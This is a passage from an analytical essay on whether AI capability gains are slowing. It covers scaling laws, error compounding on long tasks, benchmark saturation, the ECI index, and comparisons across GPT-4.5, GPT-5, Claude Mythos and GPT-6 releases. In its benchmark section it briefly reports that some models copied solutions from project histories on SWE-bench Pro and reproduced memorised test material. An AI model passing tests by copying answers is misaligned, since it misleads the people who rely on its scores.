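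*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes the record as mixed, but cites a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). They found that loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes, designs and training settings, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. This is compatible with irregular trends, because models with the same loss can have the same score even if scores fall and then rise as loss decreases. But comparing loss between companies is risky, because each company trains on different data.

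Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, scores followed

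−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to a score missed by 4.4 to 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think that errors from the two stages compound.

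The formula gives an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis. If each tenfold rise in compute halves −ln Q, a score that starts at 2% would rise to 14%, 38%, 61%, 78%, 88% and 94%, with gains of about 12, 24, 23, 17, 10 and 6 points. Someone who saw only the first three scores would report an acceleration, and someone who saw only the last three a slowdown, although every model followed the same law.

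Krajewski and colleagues don't refute the 39% figure. They studied fewer and more popular benchmarks, and when fitting the formula they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, where results are noisiest. They also warn that scores on tests combining several kinds of question can still change irregularly. Their largest run used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and they tested models before the later training stages. They show that some scores are predictable over a modest range with a fixed training recipe, but a company would want to know more than that before spending billions.

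### What the best models get from their compute

Those later stages can change the relationship between compute and scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked whether about 98% of newer ones stayed below it.

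On four of the six benchmarks, the boundary held from one period to the next, with the share of models below it within 2 points of the expected 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, and its estimated value for a model with 13 billion parameters went from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies more on knowledge, the estimate for a model of that size rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

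A larger model may score only slightly higher on a mathematics test that small models have nearly mastered, but much higher on a test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues treat the moving boundary in mathematics as a sign of algorithmic progress. Their curves level off at high compute because they chose a type of curve that has to level off, so the flattening is not evidence of a plateau in ability.

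### How small gains in accuracy add up over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests made of short questions can hide large gains on long tasks. They start with a simple model in which every step of a task succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing H steps is p^H. To find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s, set

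p^H = s

and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5:

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps to the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, and raising it to 99.9% adds another 555. When accuracy is high, this length is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Requiring an 80% chance of success cuts all these lengths by about two thirds but leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

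In a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", LeCun used the same arithmetic, with similar assumptions, to argue against language models. If p stays fixed, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer. Sinha and colleagues instead ask what happens when p rises from one model to the next.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. It didn't need to know anything else or decide what to do next.

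Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any working. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the chance of a fully correct run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best model, the largest Qwen3. Larger models lasted for clearly more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

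They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not get past six. Models trained to reason at length did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
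| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

If the formula holds, GPT-5 got 99.99% of steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.81%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single additions, but GPT-5 completed about 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Do the formula's assumptions hold?

The first assumption is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues found this was false for the models that answered without writing out their working. At a constant accuracy of 99%, the largest Qwen3 would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns, but its accuracy fell as the task went on.

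They tested two explanations for the decline, the length of the record and the errors in it, by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When they corrected all of those answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length caused part of the decline. When they inserted more wrong answers, accuracy fell further. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text it is continuing contains its earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning.

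Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no problem with length over 100 turns, but they still self-conditioned. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or that removing their earlier working from the text may help. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped. Asking models to check their own answers gave mixed results, because this used up space and introduced new errors.

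An error rate that rises during a task can greatly reduce the benefit of better accuracy. If the rate starts at 1% and grows by 0.02 percentage points with each step, the model has an even chance of completing about 47 steps, instead of 69 at a constant 1%. If both numbers are ten times smaller, the length rises to about 220 steps. That is less than a fivefold gain, compared with the tenfold gain the original formula predicts for a constant error rate.

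The second assumption, that a model never recovers from a mistake, errs in the opposite direction. A programmer who makes a typing error usually sees an error message and fixes it. If a model has 99% accuracy per step but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and the length of task it can complete rises from 69 steps to 693. A model could therefore become much better at long tasks by repairing more of its mistakes, with no change in its accuracy on single steps.

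Real errors may also cluster. A model might complete most tasks flawlessly but fail whenever a task needs one particular skill. Its average accuracy per step is then a poor guide to how long a task it can complete, and making the other steps more reliable won't prevent those failures.

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well at their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well at long real-world tasks, where the model must also choose among many possible actions. They reviewed records of failures on three more realistic tests and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though deciding which steps were wrong was partly subjective. Their formula shows how shrinking gains in accuracy can produce growing gains in task length, but measurements of real tasks are needed to establish whether this happens in real work.

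### Why scores flatten near 100%

A percentage score can't rise above 100, so its gains must eventually shrink however fast the models improve. If one model raises the top score from 50% to 90%, the next can add at most 10 points. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years.

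The standard way to describe this is a logistic curve, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The formula gives models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 ARC-AGI scores of about 25%, 72%, 96% and 99%. Each model is 10 points more capable than the one before, but the scores rise by 47, 24 and 3 percentage points.

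### How the ECI tries to avoid the ceiling

The ECI reverses this calculation, using scores from many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy test and model B scores 95%. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is about 25 points more capable than A, and C is about 22 points more capable than B. That puts C about 47 points ahead of A, even though they never took the same test and C's score was lower than A's.

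Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 41 benchmarks. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalization, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so a steady trend in the index is not built in. The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

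The method's main weakness is its assumption that one number can represent all abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that this assumption is false but defends it as a simple starting point. The method predicted scores fairly well on most benchmarks with enough data, but some Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

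*Messier* (2026) provides a partial check on the ECI by applying a similar method to a separate collection of results. Its ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But similar rankings don't show that the distances between models are right, and those distances determine whether progress has slowed.

Epoch intends a 10-point gain on the ECI to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. On a given benchmark, this gain always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This is a reasonable convention, but other useful quantities can grow at different rates. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. A steady rise in the ECI would then mean exponential growth in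 task length.

### When scores overstate the gains

Scores can also exaggerate progress, especially when models have seen the answers. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and a model solves one when its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

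Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a specific function name, and others checked for unrequested features. OpenAI also probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some original problems or solutions, which means that this material was in their training data.

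These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If models can't solve any of them, the maximum score is about 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% then means that the score on the sound problems rose from 90% to 97%, which cuts the failures by more than two thirds. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the later model solved 31 flawed problems from memory and the earlier model solved none, there was no real gain, because the later model's score on the sound problems was only 89%, about the same as the earlier model's 90%.

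This weakens Stanford HAI's main example of continuing progress, the rise from 60% to near 100% on this benchmark. OpenAI's February 2026 figure, 80.9%, is well below that. To score near 100%, a model would also have to pass many tests that reject correct solutions, which is hard without having seen the original fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that partial fixes could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark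 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the broken tasks can't explain all of that. Even if the earlier model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the later model passed all of them, the score on the other 482 would still have doubled from 35% to 70%. Copied solutions to those sound tasks could account for some of the remaining gain, but the audit doesn't show how much.

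Mathematics tests have flaws too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of its collection of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42% of the full FrontierMath set. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so such errors can make a strong model appear to have reached a plateau.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without using the test's questions, for example by training it on many similar problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate the ECI, because faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Zhang and colleagues looked for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by comparing them with scores on an older test, MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could have been due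 to chance (p = 0.15). With 90 models in the comparison, they could not rule out a modest effect.

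## Did newer generations of models improve less than older ones?

People usually compare a new model's improvement with the jump from OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 70 times the 3 × 10²³ given for GPT-3 in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 could handle tasks 36 times as long as GPT-3 could, as measured by METR's time horizon. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5, which came between them, as a proof of concept that was not useful for much else. By contrast, Duolingo, Stripe, Morgan Stanley and others built GPT-4 into their products.

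A successor to GPT-4 could perform exactly as its scaling law predicts and still look disappointing beside the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With the original Chinchilla values, going from GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's lowers the predicted loss by 0.12 nats, while a further tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.04. The real difference may have been greater because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far less text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, so some of GPT-4's improvement probably came from a better balance between model size and training text.

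### GPT-4.5, the test of larger pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which news reports had called Orion, on 27 February 2025. It is the clearest public test of larger pre-training, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as a step forward in scaling pre-training, without the reasoning training used for o1 and o3-mini.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute. The accompanying system card (OpenAI, 2025) mentions an improvement of more than 10x on GPT-4's "computational efficiency". The phrase is odd because efficiency normally means how much one gets from a unit of compute. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters of chips because no single cluster had enough compute.

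Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an H100 is about three times as good as the A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4. If OpenAI ran the H100s at the 33% efficiency that tmychow assumes for GPT-4, training took between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 5 to 20 times GPT-4's total.

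Epoch's list of large models has a lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, but it seems to be based on GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so it can't be used to judge whether the compute improved those scores as much as expected. If the higher figures are right, GPT-4.5 scored like a model with between a seventh and two thirds of its compute, which might be a sign of below-trend scaling. But compute estimates based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as 5, so error could explain most of the gap.

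OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
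| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored nearly four times as high in mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 62.5% right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini scored much higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wrote in its system card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR did a quick evaluation of an early version and estimated that its time horizon was around 30 minutes and its performance was between GPT-4o's and o1's.

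### On the curve and still a disappointment

GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o look about as large as a tenfold increase in compute should bring, or a little larger. Epoch AI finds that, above 10²⁴ operations, each tenfold increase adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-4.5 used very roughly ten times as much compute. The gain in OpenAI's table is 17.8 points. The compute estimates are so uncertain that the expected gain could be from 4 to 20 points, and better training methods must also have contributed.

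tmychow tried a different check, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and because they came out so close together, differences in method should matter less than differences in compute. tmychow fitted a curve to their benchmark scores and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 landed on the curve or above it. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Llama 3 model used less than a fifth of the compute that tmychow assumes for GPT-4.5, and companies differ in how they train a model after pre-training.

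OpenAI's own forecast would be better evidence. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told an interviewer that OpenAI makes projections from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 matched them. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* quotes him as saying that the model "lies at that next order of magnitude". His account contradicts the November 2024 reports, based on unnamed employees, that Orion had fallen short. OpenAI didn't publish the projections, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

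OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. By Lockwood's figures, GPT-4o had cost $5 and $15, and tmychow describes o3-mini as 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5. For many uses, a developer could get better answers from a model that cost a small fraction as much.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep the model in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Six weeks later it announced the withdrawal. In the notice, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said the new GPT-4.1 was as good or better in many important areas, and much cheaper and faster to run. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens. API access to GPT-4.5 ended on 14 July 2025, but the withdrawal did not affect ChatGPT, according to Techzine.

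GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence of diminishing returns in the everyday sense, but poor evidence that the scaling law failed. Similarly, Marshall's farmer might stop hoeing one field because a day's work in the next would produce more, even though more hoeing in the first would still be worthwhile.

### Other very large models

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is another common example of a failed attempt at scaling. Meta previewed it in April 2025, while it was still training. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

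Meta's Behemoth used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, the company's largest model of the year before. Epoch's preliminary estimate is 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations for Behemoth, against 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the earlier model. Under the Chinchilla formula, that increase lowers the reducible loss by 5%. A large improvement would have had to come from better methods, so Behemoth's delay is mainly evidence about Meta's methods.

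xAI's Grok models are a more interesting case. Epoch puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 22 times GPT-4's compute, and Grok 4 used slightly more. Transformer reports that experts did not consider Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which it describes as smaller models. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". If he is right, Grok 4 shows that a company with weaker methods can spend a lot of compute just to draw level. To measure the return on that compute, xAI would have to train a smaller Grok with the same methods.

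### GPT-5 and the talk of a plateau

Within days of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, many people decided that progress had stalled or soon would. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" He argued that refining models after pre-training was not strengthening them as thoroughly as scaling once had. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) described a "downshift in the pace of innovation from giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry.

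GPT-5's test results were mixed. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found that the model matched the trend on FrontierMath and its competitors on GPQA, but trailed Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

The name GPT-5 had led people to expect much more of the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version, and GPT-5 would have needed more than 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though neither figure is public. That would make it the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor.

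Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. The new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

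OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors, especially Anthropic, were winning customers in programming. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI was also using its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

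So people who treated GPT-5 as a test of a hundredfold scale-up were mistaken about how much compute went into training it. Its performance is very weak evidence of what a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute could do. The same is true of most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, which used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch.

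### Comparing the two jumps

Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found large gains in both. For each step, it used benchmarks that were prominent at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with. It could not use the same set for both because models had nearly solved most of the tests on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score before GPT-5 was released. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU.

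This choice of benchmarks probably makes both steps look larger than they were. A test on which the old model did badly has plenty of room for improvement, and researchers tend to discuss tests on which models are improving. Epoch calls the comparison subjective and says it needs a more thorough statistical analysis.

METR's time horizon covers all three models on one scale, so it allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, a smaller increase than the earlier 36-fold rise, but it also took less time, 29 months instead of about 33. The earlier rise amounts to 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.5 months, and the later one to 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On this measure, the pace of improvement was, if anything, a little faster.

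### Why each release looks small

Many people saw a plateau partly because few of them were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* lists six OpenAI models that came out in between: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. If the 25-fold rise in time horizon had arrived in seven equal steps, each new model would have managed tasks about 1.6 times as long as the last, and someone who used them all would never have seen a large jump.

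The choice of baseline makes a large difference even over a few months. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own evaluation. That is 37 points higher than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, and 14 points higher than o3-mini, which was already available when GPT-4.5 came out. tmychow also attributes the reception of GPT-4.5 to the choice of baseline, because people compared it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023.

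Releases then came even faster, with OpenAI releasing GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1. The size of the improvement depends on the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the score rose from 76.3% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 17.6% to 52.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It also reports a rise from 38.8% to 70.9% "in just a month" on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, but the 38.8% was the score of the original GPT-5, which was four months old by then.

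When models are released only months apart, measurement error can also be as large as the progress between them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data, four points above GPT-5. That gain came in a little more than three months, a rate of about 14 points a year, which matches the trend Epoch reports for the reasoning era. But the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 30 points a year. One release is therefore not enough to determine whether progress has halved or doubled.

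### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people argued that progress had sped up. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. On that index, Mythos scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Anthropic's earlier models had taken about six months to gain that much.

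Anthropic's estimate of how much its trend had steepened depended heavily on where it placed the bend. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure is essentially the slope of a line through two models, and Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would stay on that line.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compared this with outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index. He guessed that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to tasks that a model does on its own. A commenter on his post offered the simpler explanation that both charts use the same scores from Anthropic, and that Ramez Naam, who made the second chart, had only converted them to Epoch's scale to add models from OpenAI and Google.

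If the commenter is right, much of the dispute is about whether to compare Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models or with the best models from any company. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. When a company catches up, its own scores jump even if the industry's best score rises at its usual rate. The conversion is only approximate. Todd also passes on a complaint that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That error would make Anthropic's scores slightly too high, and correcting it would move Mythos closer to the trend.

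Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. If training compute also grew fivefold, that alone should add about 10 points on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use for the ECI, so a jump of 8 points would be roughly what the added compute predicts. But price is weak evidence of size, and size alone doesn't determine training compute.

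Todd considers two more exciting explanations less likely. Models might be learning general skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones, in which case the faster pace should continue. Or Anthropic's researchers might have become so productive with AI that the company was improving its models three times as fast. Todd doubts the second explanation because he thinks the real gain in researchers' output was far below the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey, and Anthropic credited the advances it could identify to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

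### GPT-6 Astra and after

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A year earlier, Epoch had predicted that a GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Latent Space called it the first "Stargate" model, after OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Both descriptions fit Epoch's prediction, but neither is a measurement of training compute.

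The scores are hard to compare with earlier gains because several are at or near the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, called the model a step change. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up it uses to compare models from different companies. The 99.9% came from a set-up with features OpenAI had designed for managing long sessions.

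The improvement looks more modest on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, where scores have more room to rise. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. A customer would notice the time saved as well as the gain of about seven points, which may look small on its own.

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and introduced a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra beat the old one by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and by 9 points on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost on both tests.

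Independent results show a smaller saving. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, compared with about 57 for the old Astra. Astra's cost per task fell by about a third, from $6.24 to $4.00, and the new Sol matched the old Astra's score for $1.01 per task. Within eleven weeks, the top score of OpenAI's models rose by about 5 points, and the cost of matching the old top score fell by more than 80%.

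OpenAI also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* explains that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model was used. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65. The two tests put different companies ahead, and the discrepancy between them is about as large as a 5-point gain between generations.

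### A version number is not a unit of compute

Nobody outside the companies can work out the return on compute from these releases, because there are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, only guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that training Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations. If so, a run of that size came earlier than You had expected, since he told Transformer he didn't foresee one until 2027.

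Comparing models by name can't show whether newer generations improved less than older ones. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had kept that name, GPT-5 would have been an expensive model that did worse than o3-mini at mathematics, and talk of a plateau would have started six months earlier, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

Even with exact figures for the final training run, it would be unclear which compute to count towards a model. If only the final runs count, GPT-5 looks like the opposite of diminishing returns, because it did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller run. But Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for the experiments that made the smaller run possible. Developers can also use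 a large model to write training text for a small one, and including the large model's compute would raise the small one's total.

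## Do reasoning models avoid diminishing returns?

Reasoning models have diminishing returns too. They gave developers two more things to scale, reasoning training and inference compute, and developers had spent so little on either that the first large increases were cheap. Those increases kept scores rising after the disappointments of late 2024, which is evidence against predictions of a stall. The rise in scores neither undermines nor confirms Sutskever's narrower claim that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

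### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rises with more reinforcement learning in one chart and with more compute spent on each answer in the other. The points in both lie close to a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each added unit of compute improves accuracy by less than the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that such an axis is unusual and can easily make progress that requires exponentially more compute look healthy.

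OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimates that both charts cover about a hundredfold range, and that accuracy on the inference chart goes from roughly 20% to 80%. That gives 30 points for each tenfold increase:

| Compute per answer (units) | Accuracy | Gain | Gain per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 10 | 50% | 30 points | 3.3 points |
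| 100 | 80% | 30 points | 0.33 points |

This is the same curve as the imaginary company's in the first section, and progress can again stay steady if compute keeps multiplying. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. If the compute spent on each answer grew 4.6x a year, accuracy on this curve would rise by about 20 points a year until it neared 100%. In practice, more users also compete for that capacity.

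How far thinking time can replace a bigger model depends on the task. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who found that 20 seconds of thought per poker hand helped a program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Few tasks seem to benefit that much from extra thinking time. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five sizes of one family of reasoning models, up to 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems each, and found that larger models could solve larger and harder problems.

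### How reasoning training works, and where it levels off

In a common form of reasoning training, the model attempts the same problem perhaps 16 times and a program grades each answer. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

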